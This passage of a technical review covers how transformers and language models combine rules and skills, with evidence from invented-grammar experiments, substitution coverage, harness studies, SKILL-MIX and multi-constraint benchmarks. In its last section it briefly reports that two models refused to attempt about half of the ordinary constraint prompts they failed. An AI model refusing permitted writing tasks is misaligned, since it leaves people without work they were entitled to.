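Failure at the second level can count against the rule reading, but success would be evidence only about behaviour. Nobody has reached the third level yet. According to Willkomm and colleagues, researchers have traced the internal steps for single tasks, such as applying one function, but not for a whole grammar.

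Willkomm and colleagues worked on the first two levels. They rebuilt Lake and Baroni's transformer and also tested the three networks that Lake and Baroni had released, which had limits similar to those of the rebuilt one. A recurrent network they trained by the same method did worse on most tests.

At the first level, the rebuilt transformer answered 95.2% of 2,000 new queries correctly. A version trained and tested without the study examples scored about 6%, so the transformer was clearly using them. But a refined count confirmed that most of the test grammars had familiar structures. A rule form is a function rule without its particular words, such as "repeat the colour before this word three times". Of the 200 test grammars, 178 reused a combination of three rule forms from training, 21 combined familiar forms in a new way, and only one contained a new form.

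The queries were mostly easy as well. Accuracy was only 74.0% on the minority of queries where the last rule to apply takes phrases of any length on both sides, as the rule for "kiki" does. The overall score therefore shows mainly that the network can use new words in structures it has practised, which is what both readings predict.

The human-like mistakes in the training do not fully explain the confusion of "twice" and "thrice". A network trained without those mistakes gave more consistent answers overall, with 92.6% of its randomly drawn answers correct, compared with 83.8% for the main version. But the same episode was among the three worst for every network that Willkomm and colleagues tested.

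### Longer phrases

Accuracy fell as queries got longer, from 98.4% for two-word phrases to 64.5% for eight-word phrases. All of these lengths occurred in training, and the network could still reproduce at least 99% of the study examples. Accuracy also fell when the grammar and study examples stayed the same and only the queries got longer. Accuracy was 16.3% for nine-word phrases, one word longer than the longest in training, and below 1% for phrases of ten or more words.

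The cause could be limited memory rather than missing rules, as with people's errors on deeply nested sentences. However, the network also struggled with phrases that contained only colour words, which only require translating each word in turn. For eight-word phrases of this kind, it was right 98.8% of the time when they repeated a single word, but 64.0% when they mixed several.

Accuracy also varied among phrases of the same length that used the same rule. Willkomm and colleagues tested a rule like "kiki" on seven-word phrases. The network got 74–78% right when one side of the function word had a single word, and 36–51% when both sides had more than one. Only 8% of training queries had six or more words, so limited practice could explain these declines, but so could limited memory. The length tests alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

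### Changing one property of a rule

Willkomm and colleagues next changed the rules. A function rule specifies which words must surround the function word and what pattern of colours to output. Suppose "gazzer" takes one word on each side, and "dax gazzer wif" gives RED RED RED RED GREEN RED RED. In training, each of 19 seven-colour patterns like this appeared with function words that accept longer phrases, but never with one that takes exactly one word on each side. The 19 new pairings therefore combined familiar parts.

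In other episodes, the researchers changed a property that had been the same in all training grammars, such as the position of the function word. The study examples showed these changed rules as often as the familiar ones.

| Rule in the study examples | Study examples reproduced | New queries correct |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar pairing | 100% | 96% |
| New pairing of familiar parts | 100% | 95% |
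| Function word before its single argument ("fep dax") | 91% | 45% |
| Three arguments instead of one or two | 100% | 34% |
| Two arguments, one of which the rule ignores | 99–100% | 31–40% |
| Function word before or after both of its arguments | 68–69% | 13–15% |

An argument here is a word or phrase that the function word acts on. Willkomm and colleagues conclude that the network substitutes new words into familiar structures rather than inferring the rule from the examples. If it had inferred that "fep" triples a colour, "fep dax" should have been about as easy as "dax fep", because the examples showed both equally often.

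The errors support this conclusion. On the simplest queries with the function word first, the network usually gave one colour for each word. In another test, the rule was that "fep" changes nothing, so "dax fep" means RED. Every function word in training had produced at least two colours, and the transformers answered RED RED to at least 95% of such queries. In a third test, the examples implied that a single word stood for two colours. The rebuilt network reproduced all 14 examples in 328 of 1,000 such episodes, but in all 328 it gave only one colour when the query was that word alone.

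But the new pairings are less novel than they sound. Answers in training never exceeded eight colours, so training could include almost no seven-colour patterns with longer phrases on either side. The network could not tell from the study examples whether it was seeing a new pairing or a familiar rule that happened to have single words around it. Willkomm and colleagues acknowledge that only the hidden grammar was new. The 95% is therefore weak evidence that the network can recombine parts of rules.

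The failures are also limited as evidence. In the last row of the table, the network could not reproduce many of the study examples, so its errors on new queries may not be failures to extend the rule. Lake and Baroni had also said they did not expect success outside the range of the training. Some networks did better there than others. On one of the rules that ignore an argument, the version trained without human-like mistakes scored 66%, while the other transformers scored 25–31%.

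### Right parts, wrong whole

The last experiment stayed within the training range and tested whether the network could combine two rules it handled well separately. One function word, "kiki", swaps what is on its left with what is on its right. The other, "tufa" in this illustration, leaves the order unchanged. Each episode's study examples showed both words alone and in two-word combinations, and the network reproduced every example. To make sure each query had only one possible answer, Willkomm and colleagues checked every grammar that fitted the examples.

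Take the query "dax kiki wif tufa lug kiki zup", with the same colours as before. In one version of the grammar, the correct answer takes three steps:

1. "Wif tufa lug" keeps its order: GREEN BLUE.
2. The first "kiki" swaps RED with that block: GREEN BLUE RED.
3. The second "kiki" swaps the result with YELLOW: YELLOW GREEN BLUE RED.

Willkomm and colleagues also gave the network two parts of this task as separate queries. The inner part, "dax kiki wif tufa lug", covers the first two steps. The outer part, "wif lug dax kiki zup", supplies the words for the correct intermediate result and leaves only the final swap. Across 5,000 sets of queries, the network answered both parts correctly in 98.8% of cases but answered none of the full queries correctly.

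They also tested the opposite arrangement, with "tufa" at both ends and "kiki" in the middle, in a version of the grammar that groups the words differently. The network always got both parts right, but it answered only 2.6% of the full queries correctly. A network trained without human-like mistakes did no better, with 0% and 2.0%.

In about 80% of cases, the network answered the first kind of query by reversing all the colours, which here gives YELLOW BLUE GREEN RED. That would be right if all three function words were "kiki". The network gave the right colours but treated the phrase as if it contained only one rule.

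These two arrangements had the lowest accuracy of those tested. On other queries that mixed the two rules three times, accuracy ranged from 26.1% to 98.8%. A learner that applied the rules step by step should not be nearly perfect on some arrangements and always wrong on another.

One explanation is that the network could carry out each step but could not hold the intermediate result, because it has to answer without writing anything down. Splitting the query removes the need to hold that result, and the network then succeeds. Willkomm and colleagues point out that it was perfect on queries of the same length with three uses of "kiki", so length and the number of steps cannot be the whole problem. But three uses of "kiki" in a row just reverse the colours, which a network can do without any intermediate result, so this comparison does not rule out the memory explanation.

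Even if that explanation is right, the experimenters did part of the work by deciding where to divide the phrase and supplying the correct result of the first part. A network with the rules and enough room to work would have to do both itself. The experiment also shows that correct answers about each part of an instruction do not guarantee that a model has worked out the whole, which matters to anyone checking whether it has understood.

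### How far the failures reach

Lake and Baroni's condition that new episodes must resemble the training episodes accounts for the collapse beyond eight words and most of the failures with changed rules. It accounts less well for the failed chains, because their length and rule forms were within the training range and the study examples demonstrated both rules. The network may still have had too little practice with chains, since about three quarters of the training queries applied at most one function rule. But that would mean its success depends on how much it has practised a particular structure, as the recombination reading predicts.

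A more serious gap is that nobody knows how people would do with the changed rules or the three-step chains. Lake and Baroni claimed only human-like systematicity, and people got about a fifth of the original queries wrong. If people also solved the parts but failed on the whole, the network's errors would support the claim that it resembles them. Willkomm and colleagues accept that their results do not refute the method as a model of human learning.

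This gap matters less for judging whether a network has grasped an instruction, because a wrong answer to the full query is wrong even if people make the same mistake. Human data could still help explain the error, for example by showing whether people's errors on such chains come from limited memory.

It is harder to say what the results mean for larger models. Willkomm and colleagues found that widening the network from 32 to 128 units per layer raised benchmark accuracy from 22.1% to 93.4%, but doubling the width again added only 2.1 percentage points. This suggests that the remaining benchmark errors did not come from a shortage of capacity. The researchers did not report chain test results for the wider networks, though, and even the widest was tiny compared with current language models.

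Large models also don't need this special training to pick up rules from examples. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that the ability to combine rules learned from examples in the prompt also emerges in language models trained on large amounts of text. Willkomm and colleagues suspect that vast training data may hide the same weakness in such models, but they did not test any. Many language models can also write out intermediate steps before answering, which the networks trained on invented grammars could not do.

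More varied training might remove the failures or only move them to longer and less familiar chains. Goodale and Mascarenhas note that every training grammar had exactly four colour words and three function words, and that a rule could repeat a word's colour five times but not nine. A broader range of grammars would be easy to generate. Willkomm and colleagues expect that adding the failed chains to the training would make one more structure familiar to the network without enabling it to work out new ones. They propose testing this by training on a wider range and then repeating the chain test on combinations still missing from the training. If the network also succeeded on those, the result would support the rule reading in a way the original benchmark could not.

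## How far substitution of familiar parts can go

The view that models succeed by recombining familiar parts is hard to test while "familiar" stays vague, because a critic can explain any result by deciding afterwards whether the parts were familiar enough. In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) define the idea precisely enough that researchers can tell from the training data alone which new inputs a learner could reach by substitution.

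### Functional equivalence and coverage

Two input fragments are functionally k-equivalent if they appear in the same surroundings at least k times in the training data and swapping one for the other never changes the answer, so a higher k requires more evidence.

Chang and colleagues use this equivalence to build a substitution graph. Each possible input is a point, and a line joins two points if their inputs differ only by equivalent fragments. The k-coverage of the training data is the set of inputs connected to a training example by a chain of lines. They define pattern matching as generalization within that set.

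Here is a tiny invented case. The answer t depends on three symbols in two steps:

t = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃)

The first step turns x₁ and x₂ into an intermediate value, and the second step combines this value with x₃. The learner sees only complete inputs and their answers.

| Training input | Answer |
|---|---|
| A B G | R |
| C D G | R |
| A B H | S |
| C D H | S |
| A B J | T |
| E F K | U |

AB and CD give the same answer as each other in two contexts, with G and with H, so they are equivalent for k = 1 and k = 2, but not for k = 3. Replacing CD with AB in the unseen input CDJ gives ABJ, which is in the training data, so CDJ lies inside coverage and the learner can answer T.

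The unseen input E F J is outside coverage. Suppose that f₁ maps AB, CD and EF to the same value, P. The right answer is then T again, but EF has never appeared with the same third symbol as AB or CD, so the learner has no evidence that EF is interchangeable with either. One more training example, A B K with the answer U, would bring E F J inside coverage for k = 1. Coverage depends on the data and the choice of k, not on the kind of learner.

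This definition is stricter than the kind of swap in the red-ball example. Replacing "red" with "blue" changes which object the agent should find, so the two words are not functionally equivalent. "Red" and "crimson" might be, if swapping them never changed the target object. The definition excludes substitutions that also change the answer, such as replacing RED with YELLOW in the invented grammars, so the limits below do not necessarily apply to such substitutions.

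### Two-step tasks with random tables

Chang and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers from scratch on two-step tasks with 50 symbols. They filled in the tables for f₁ and f₂ at random, which removed other regularities that a network might exploit. Training used only 70% of the entries in each table. One test set combined these entries in new ways. Each input in a control set required at least one entry that was absent from training.

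With 5,000 training examples, the whole main test set was already inside coverage for k = 1, so a learner that needed only one comparison could have answered every item correctly, but the networks needed more than one. In a run with 10,000 examples, accuracy rose with the amount of supporting evidence, and items with little support improved late, even over 50,000 passes through the data. Accuracy on the control set stayed at chance, about 1 in 50, however long training went on.

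We can learn little about networks in particular from the chance result. A random table gives no clue to its missing entries, so even a person who fully understood the two-step structure would have to guess them. Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025), in *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, make a similar complaint about a COGS task that no current model could do. They argue that its training data leave the right answer ambiguous or even contradict it.

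Some of the need for repeated evidence is also reasonable. With 50 symbols, two randomly chosen pairs have the same intermediate value about 1 time in 50. Pairs with different values also give the same answer in a shared context about 1 time in 50, by coincidence. So the chance that two pairs are interchangeable is only about 50% after one match, but about 98% after two.

The amount of training data needed is more informative. Chang and colleagues proved that a learner confined to k-coverage needs training data that grows roughly as nᶜ, where n is the number of symbols and c = 2.5 − 0.5/k. For k = 2, the predicted exponent is 2.25 and they measured 2.26, so doubling the number of symbols multiplies the data needed by almost five. For three-step tasks they measured 2.58, which means about six times the data. These exponents stayed the same when the networks grew from 68 million to 1.5 billion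 parameters. Results for Mamba, a different architecture, also fell within the predicted range on the two-step task. The match between prediction and measurement suggests that the networks relied on substitution here, although the tables were random and so left little else to learn from.

The task becomes much harder when one symbol affects the answer along two paths. In this version, x₂ feeds into the first step and also directly into the second. AB and CD may both give P in the first step, but the second step now receives B in one case and D in the other, so the answers can differ and the pairs are no longer interchangeable. An instruction such as "put the red ball in the box of the same colour" has this form, because "red" picks out both the ball and the box.

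Networks mastered the plain two-step task with around 20,000 examples. They failed on the two-path version even with 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible combinations of the entries used in training. Scaling up to 1.5 billion parameters made no significant difference. However, one network reached 96% after 36,000 passes through the data.

Writing out the reasoning helped networks handle longer chains. When Chang and colleagues trained networks to write each intermediate value before the answer, the exponent for three-step tasks fell from 2.58 to 1.76. Tasks with two, three and five steps then had almost the same exponent, since each had become a series of single steps. Writing out the intermediate values also raised accuracy on the two-path task, but not to the perfect score networks reached on the plain task under the same conditions.

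### What the networks represent

Chang and colleagues also compared the networks' internal activity for inputs that had the same intermediate value with activity for inputs that did not. Inputs with the same value clustered, and the clusters were tighter where the training data gave more support. There were no clusters outside coverage. Causal tracing, a technique for finding which internal states an output depends on, indicated that the networks used the clusters to produce their answers.

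In the plain two-step task, a cluster can reasonably be called a representation of structure. The cluster for P works like a variable in a program, because the second step can use it whether it came from AB or CD. Vegner and colleagues look for reusable internal parts that the processing works on, and by that standard the cluster is a modest kind of structure. The definition of pattern matching concerns the evidence in the data and leaves open how a network makes the substitution. A network could do so by computing the same intermediate value for both pairs, so inside coverage the rule reading and the recombination reading can both be true of the same network.

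Accuracy on the two-path task reveals little about whether a network has learned reusable parts. The network that reached 96% had learned the answers using separate clusters for P with B and P with D, without a single reusable cluster for P. Conversely, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) found in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* that language models reliably form compositional representations of adjective-noun phrases, but that these representations do not consistently lead to success on tasks.

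Chang and colleagues name two mechanisms that can let a learner generalize beyond coverage. One uses a general property of a function. If the order of x₁ and x₂ never matters, a learner that notices this can answer B A J from A B J without ever having seen BA. The other uses an operation that occurs in more than one place. A learner that knows what "the mother of" does can apply it twice to understand "the mother of the mother of". Ordinary language has many such regularities, but the random tables were designed to exclude them. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) reports that standard networks generalize across tasks that share a compositional structure as data and model size grow, provided training covers the range of tasks well enough.

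### New sequences of familiar operations

The two-step experiments vary the inputs to a fixed task, whereas a new instruction often requires a new sequence of operations. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues tested small transformers on such sequences in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026). The operations were six functions that each change a string of letters. For example, "filter" keeps only the vowels, and "mode" returns the most frequent letter. The researchers trained the models on some sequences and tested them on others. "Direct" models gave only the final string, while "step-by-step" models also wrote out the intermediate ones.

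Two different sequences of operations can give the same result, which Pruthi and colleagues call composition equivalence. For "banana", filter then mode gives "a", and so does mode then filter. For "bubble", the order matters, since filter then mode gives "e" and mode then filter gives nothing. Because of this overlap, a network trained on one order can often pass a test on the other without combining anything.

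The researchers varied the share of test sequences that had an equivalent in training. As this share rose from none to all, the accuracy of direct models on sequences of six functions rose from almost zero to between 70% and 80%. Two sequences counted as equivalent here if their outputs matched on at least 1% of strings. Even weak overlap helped. When the researchers used a threshold of 95% instead, direct models scored 84% on a split with supposedly no overlap, because many partly matching sequences were now divided between training and test.

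Another data set used six random one-to-one tables as the functions, so no two sequences did the same thing. Direct models got 0% of the new sequences right, even with only two functions, while step-by-step models were nearly perfect. This failure is more informative than the chance accuracy on random two-step tables, because here the training data can determine the answer. For example, training might include "f then h", "k then h" and "k then g", but not "f then g". One-to-one tables can be reversed, so a learner could work out "f then g" by applying "f then h", undoing "k then h", and applying "k then g".

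Step-by-step models still depended on module coverage, the extent to which training shows each function in the positions, and next to the neighbours, that it has in the test. Both kinds of model got steadily worse as the positions in training and test grew more different. Even models that wrote out the steps needed training on each function in similar positions.

Pruthi and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama3-8B, a pretrained language model, when it predicted the output of computer programs. Fine-tuning on different programs that computed the same function raised accuracy substantially, but accuracy barely improved for functions with no counterpart in the fine-tuning data. Replacing the functions' names with random strings did not change this. The programs also differed in ways the researchers could not control, and they do not claim that equivalence is the only cause.

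The results suggest that a test sequence should count as new only if it does something new. The same distinction may matter in training. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, report that a few fine-tuning examples without shortcuts were enough to teach language models to combine operations in new programs, while ten times as many examples that allowed shortcuts had no effect.

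### Predicting errors from internal geometry

Coverage is hard to calculate for a large language model because its training data is so large. *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; presented in a Harvard Kempner Institute post, November 2026) examines the finished model instead. Its method is meant to predict which combinations of concepts a model will get wrong, without running the model on them.

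The method assumes that a network stores concepts as directions in its internal activity. The network has more concepts than directions at right angles to one another, so some concepts' directions overlap. Smolensky's scheme, which relied on role codes at right angles, shows the effect of overlap. If the code for loved one in the example of John and Mary were (1, 0) instead of (0.8, −0.6), the same calculation would give (2.8, 2.6), which is John's code plus 0.6 times Mary's.

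Lu and colleagues measure this overlap as compositional interference. For a combination with m features, whose directions are a₁ to aₘ, it is

CI = maxᵢ (1/m) Σⱼ≠ᵢ |cos(aᵢ, aⱼ)|

The cosine is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones. The formula adds up each feature's overlap with the others and takes the largest total.

The researchers first trained small transformers on SCAN. Excluding models that were almost always right or almost always wrong, ranking commands by interference identified the hard ones better than random ordering did. They then asked pretrained models two-step questions, such as "What year was the author of *1984* born?", using only cases where the model could answer both parts separately. The correlation between interference and accuracy was −0.855 for Llama-3.2-3B and similarly strong for two larger models, OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B.

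Another test paired facts with languages. Lu and colleagues measured the overlap between a fact's representation in English and the directions typical of the target language. In three models, this overlap predicted errors better than the baseline did for every language except Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B. They suggest that this model's bilingual training let it store facts directly in Chinese, so it could recall them without combining a fact with a language.

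The correlation of −0.855 comes from groups of questions with similar interference, and group averages usually correlate more strongly than single cases. The method also needs some combined examples, because the researchers used a tenth of the data to choose which layer to measure. They observed the angles without changing them, so a third factor could cause both the overlap and the errors. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (An and Du, 2026) offers a related measure for SCAN-style tasks, based on how far the internal state for a phrase departs from a regular combination of the states for its parts.

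This does not clearly support either reading. A conventional program that applied a rule to clean symbols would not do worse because two symbols had similar codes, but a network could have the rule and still encode its inputs inaccurately.

### Software that splits the task

If a network is unreliable at combining parts, software outside it can do some of the combining. This software, called a harness, determines what text each call to the language model contains and what happens to the output. Zhang and Khattab (2026) argue in a July post, *Language model harnesses are compositional generalizers*, that leading transformers are still poor at solving new problems by combining familiar ones. They say a good harness can make each call familiar even when the whole task is new.

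Their main example is the recursive language model, which keeps a long input outside the model's context window. The model writes code that splits the input, sends the pieces to further model calls and combines the results. To count the spam in a thousand messages, the code might send them out in batches of ten, and the same code would work for a million messages.

In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, a fuller version from November, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model in this harness on short tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. Its scores on the long tasks closely followed its scores on the short ones. Without a harness, the same model often did better on the short training tasks but improved less on the long ones.

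*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why it can help to give each model call less information. For example, if only the last digit is kept at each step, add(square(double(2)), 1) has intermediate results of 4 and 6 and a final answer of 7. A model given the whole calculation may learn to copy some earlier number that happened to match the answer in training. The paper proves that such a model can represent the correct rule with little overhead, but a learner that prefers the simplest rule fitting its data may still choose the shortcut. A call given only square(4) has no other numbers to copy. *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn* (Marincat, 2026) tested sixty systems of four modules each and found that hiding evidence from modules raised accuracy on held-out combinations by a median of about 85 percentage points. Which feature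 of the hiding mattered is still unclear.

The harness cannot be the whole explanation. On eight harder benchmarks, before any extra training, the 30-billion-parameter model averaged 15.3 points in the recursive harness and 22.6 without it. Qwen3.8-27B, a stronger model, averaged 46.1 with the harness and 30.5 without. In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) ran the same models in two full coding harnesses and found no clear average advantage for either, but did not compare them with using no harness.

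The division of credit between a model and its software can also change, because training can give the network an ability that had depended on the software. In *Harness-Zero*, Song (2026) trained a model on behaviour that a specialised harness had guided, and then removed the harness. Success rose from 23.3% to 44.3%, slightly above the 41.7% with the harness attached.

To judge whether the model grasps an instruction, we need to know who divides the task. The experimenters divided it in the invented-grammar experiment with split queries, but in the recursive harness the model writes the code that divides it. If that code handles any number of pieces, the rule reading is literally true of the code. Even then, the model may have written it by reusing a familiar program. Zhang and colleagues found that the model's top-level steps on long tasks strongly resembled those in successful training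 runs. On the eight harder benchmarks, which did not directly share the structure of the short training tasks, the same training raised the average score by only 7.0 points for the weaker model and 2.4 for the stronger one.

A further version of the stronger model, RLM-27B, gained 12.4 points with help from another AI model. Claude Opus 5.5 studied separate examples of each benchmark and proposed programs for solving them, and RLM-27B then trained on artificial tasks with the same solutions. Zhang and colleagues also gave RLM-27B chains of four tasks in which each correct answer unlocked the next, and it completed 55.2% of them. When given a hint to pass the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself, it completed only 47.2%, but training on examples of doing so raised this to 77.5%.

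## Language models asked to combine many skills or constraints

Outsiders can rarely check which combinations of skills appeared in a language model's pretraining data, so *SKILL-MIX* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) uses a counting argument. If a program picks several skills at random from a long list, there are so many possible combinations that most cannot have occurred even in a huge body of text. A model that succeeds often enough must therefore be handling some combinations for the first time.

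### The test

The list has 101 language skills, each with a Wikipedia entry or listing, so all of them will have appeared in any large model's training data. One is the red herring, an irrelevant point that distracts from the question. Another is the statistical syllogism, which infers that something is true of one member of a group because it is true of most members. For each test item, a program draws k skills and one of 100 topics, such as gardening or sewing. The model reads a definition and an example of each skill, then writes a text on the topic that uses all k skills in at most k − 1 sentences. It can then revise its answer once.

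One item asked for a text about dueling with a metaphor, a statistical syllogism, a self-serving bias and some everyday physics. GPT-4 wrote a boast that calls the duel a dance and victory as certain as a falling object. The speaker claims to be nimble, like most duelists of such renown, and says only uneven ground could cause a loss. The answer was one sentence too long, but GPT-4 fixed this when the researchers asked it to check. The researchers tried some four-skill items themselves, and each took them more than seven minutes.

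GPT-4 also did the main grading. A text earned one point for each skill it showed and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length limit. The figures below count only full marks as success. In the strictest version, Yu and colleagues dropped the 17 most common skills and gave no point for a skill that the text mentioned by name. GPT-4 succeeded on 95% of items with two skills, 66% with three, 48% with four, 12% with five and 8% with six. None of the nine other models succeeded on any item with four skills.

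### How much success requires new combinations

The argument compares the number of combinations that the training data could contain with the number that the model can produce.

1. With N skills and T topics, there are C(N, k) × T possible items, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k skills from N.
2. Suppose an average skill appears in a share pₛ of short passages and an average topic in a share pₜ. If they all occur independently, a particular combination appears in a share pₛᵏ × pₜ of passages.
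3. Training data with L sentences has about L short passages. It should therefore contain each combination about pₛᵏ × pₜ × L times.
4. Multiplying this by the number of possible items gives the most combinations that the training data could cover, even if no two passages covered the same one.
5. A model that succeeds on a share α of items can produce α × C(N, k) × T combinations. More than a third of these must be new if

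α > 1.5 × pₛᵏ × pₜ × L

because old combinations can then account for less than two thirds of the successes.

Yu and colleagues used RedPajama, a public collection of training text with 1.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), to estimate that pₛ is at most 0.0144, pₜ at most 0.0022 and L at most 50 billion. For five skills, the expected number of occurrences is therefore at most 0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50 billion, or about 0.068.

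| Skills | Expected occurrences of each combination | Success rate needed | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.7 | Over 100% | 48% |
| 5 | 0.068 | 10.2% | 12% |
| 6 | 0.00098 | 0.15% | 8% |

By this argument, GPT-4's 48% with four skills doesn't show that it produced new combinations, since the training data could contain every such combination several times. The result for five skills is just above the threshold. The result for six is more than 50 times the threshold, so it is the main evidence for new combinations.

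### Weak points in the count

The scores come from few items. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4 100 items for each k, then set aside those with a common skill, which should leave about 40 items with five skills and slightly over 30 with six. GPT-4's scores therefore amount to about five successes with five skills and three with six. Bad luck in the draw could easily explain why GPT-4 passed only narrowly with five skills, but three successes with six would be very surprising if the true rate were only 0.15%.

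GPT-4's training data may also have been larger than RedPajama. With 2 trillion tokens, the threshold for five skills would be 17%, and GPT-4 would not reach it. The researchers also sampled three-sentence passages, but an answer with six skills may have five sentences, and longer passages contain more skills. If the frequencies of skills and topics rose in proportion to length, the threshold for six skills would be about 5%. Assuming the larger training set as well would raise it to almost 9%, just above GPT-4's score, but this combines several pessimistic assumptions.

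Independence is the most important assumption. Yu and colleagues checked it only for pairs of skills, because larger groups were too expensive. Skills probably cluster, since a political speech may use several rhetorical devices in a paragraph and a bus timetable uses none. Suppose all the skills occurred in only half of the text, at twice their average rate. A combination of six would then be 2⁵ = 32 times as common as calculated, and the threshold would rise to 4.7%. If they occurred in only a quarter of the text, at four times their average rate, the threshold would exceed 100%. The check on pairs should have revealed clustering this simple, but skills that are independent in pairs can still cluster in larger groups.

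Having a model as grader is less damaging here because GPT-4 also judged how often the skills occur in ordinary text. If it counted too many passages as metaphors, it would overestimate pₛ as well, and the threshold would rise steeply. Yu and colleagues did find that LLaMA-2-70B favoured other LLaMA models when it graded, and that GPT-4 showed a smaller bias of the same kind. Human graders were no clear improvement, as they differed from one another more than their average differed from GPT-4. Still, with about three successes at six skills, one or two grading mistakes matter. GPT-4 also had three attempts at each item, and only the best one counted. This is a fair way to count the combinations GPT-4 can produce, but it overstates how reliably it produces them.

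Even if the count is right, these combinations need no new structure. A writer can work through the skills one clause at a time, and the sentence limit only forces two of them to share a sentence. The prompts are more like "find the red ball" than like instructions with more deeply nested phrases. Success on them rules out stored answers but is compatible with the recombination reading. Yu and colleagues claim little more than this. Critics use "stochastic parrot" for a model that only stitches together text it has seen. Yu and colleagues say GPT-4 goes beyond this, by which they mean that it correctly uses combinations absent from training.

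### Practice with other skills

In a follow-up, *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can learn to combine skills in general. They fine-tuned two small models on about 14,000 texts written by GPT-4, each using one to three skills. The texts that combined skills used only literary and rhetorical ones. The 48 held-out skills, from areas such as logic, common sense and reasoning about other minds, appeared in these texts only one at a time.

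SCAN's "jump" test had the same design, and Lake and Baroni's networks almost always failed it. Here, training on other skills raised LLaMA-2-13B's score on items with three held-out skills from 4% to 37%, and Mistral-7B's from 8% to 49%. Better knowledge of the single skills explains only part of the gain, since versions trained only on one-skill texts reached 5% and 20%, respectively. The models also improved on items with four and five skills, although no training text had more than three. But with five held-out skills, LLaMA-2-13B reached only 2% and Mistral-7B 13%.

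Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models learned a "meta-skill" of combining skills. The improvement remained when they replaced GPT-4 with Claude 3 Opus as grader, in case GPT-4 was rewarding imitations of its own style. But unlike the SCAN networks, these models had already read vast amounts of ordinary text, in which logic and common sense often occur together. Before any fine-tuning, LLaMA-2-13B was better at combining pairs of held-out skills than pairs of training skills. Fine-tuning may have drawn out an ability the models gained in pretraining. The researchers also describe the two groups of skills as "near relatives".

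### Many constraints at once

In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models prompts with 1 to 12 constraints, using only constraints that a program can check. The 36 types of constraint include writing exactly 50 words, avoiding a certain letter, and starting sentences with letters that spell a given word. A prompt might ask for a short essay on renewable energy that has exactly three paragraphs, uses no word longer than eight letters, and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Vasileva excluded combinations that no text could satisfy.

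The chance of satisfying any one constraint fell slowly as their number k grew. Averaged over all models, it closely followed

72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)

so each extra constraint cut the pass rate to about 92% of its previous level. Vasileva fitted this formula to prompts with up to eight constraints, and it then predicted the results for 9 to 12 with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. For k = 8, it gives 72.0% × 0.566, or about 40.8%, and the measured rate was 40.7%.

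The chance of satisfying every constraint in a prompt fell much faster, to 5.7% with eight constraints. Even GPT-5.5, the best model, failed more than half of the prompts with seven. According to Vasileva, this happens because failures are nearly independent, so the chance of satisfying all the constraints is roughly the product of the chances of satisfying each one, which shrinks as constraints are added.

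But if a model had an independent 40.7% chance of satisfying each constraint, it would satisfy all eight about 0.08% of the time (0.407⁸). The measured rate is about 75 times higher.

### Why the measured rate is so much higher

Much of the gap comes from averaging over very different models. Suppose one model passes each of eight constraints 80% of the time, independently of the others, and another passes none. Their average pass rate is 40%, which predicts that they satisfy all eight constraints in 0.4⁸, or 0.07%, of prompts. But the first model satisfies all eight in 0.8⁸, or about 17%, of prompts, so the average joint rate is over 8%. The real models varied almost this much. With eight constraints, GPT-5.5 passed 80.2% of individual checks and DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 12.1%. Raising each model's rate to the eighth power and then averaging gives 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 alone accounts for three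 quarters of that.

Differences among constraints have a similar effect only if easy constraints tend to appear in the same prompts. Suppose half of the constraints have a 90% pass rate and half have 10%. A model would satisfy both constraints in a random pair about 25% of the time, the same as if every constraint had a 50% pass rate. If every pair were either two easy constraints or two hard ones, the figure would be 41%. Such grouping is possible here because Vasileva had to discard about 82% of random sets of eight constraints as incompatible. A prompt cannot both ban digits and require numerals, for example. The remaining sets were not a random sample, but Vasileva does not report how much easy constraints cluster in them.

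The remaining explanation is that failures are not quite independent. Vasileva measured the correlation between failures on pairs of constraints, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always occur together. The average was only 0.067, but even a correlation this small matters over eight constraints. In a beta-binomial model, a standard model in which all pairs are equally correlated, it raises the expected rate of meeting all eight from 0.08% to about 0.5%, even if all models are equally good.

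| Assumption | Predicted success on all eight |
|---|---|
| All models pass 40.7% of checks, independently | 0.08% |
| Each model has its own pass rate, independently | 1.5% |
| Each model has its own pass rate, with a correlation of 0.067 | 2.7% |
| Measured | 5.7% |

Single models show the discrepancy too. On prompts with five constraints, Claude 4.7 Opus passed 80.2% of checks. If its failures were independent, it would have satisfied all five constraints in 33% of prompts, but it did so in at least half.

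Some of the clustering has mundane causes. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused to attempt about half of the prompts they failed, and a refusal breaks most constraints at once. Some models often left out the tags meant to mark their final answer, so the checking program also read their reasoning. Vasileva recognises that this makes all of a response's constraints fail together. But the reported correlation for each pair is the median across models, so a few models with this problem would hardly affect it.

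The claim of near-independence is therefore reasonable for a pair of constraints in a typical model, but it does not justify multiplying average pass rates. The claim also concerns only whether failures occur together in the same response. Constraints still affect one another, because the pass rate for each one falls as more are added. If that rate had stayed at 72%, independent failures would have given a joint pass rate of 7.2% with eight constraints.

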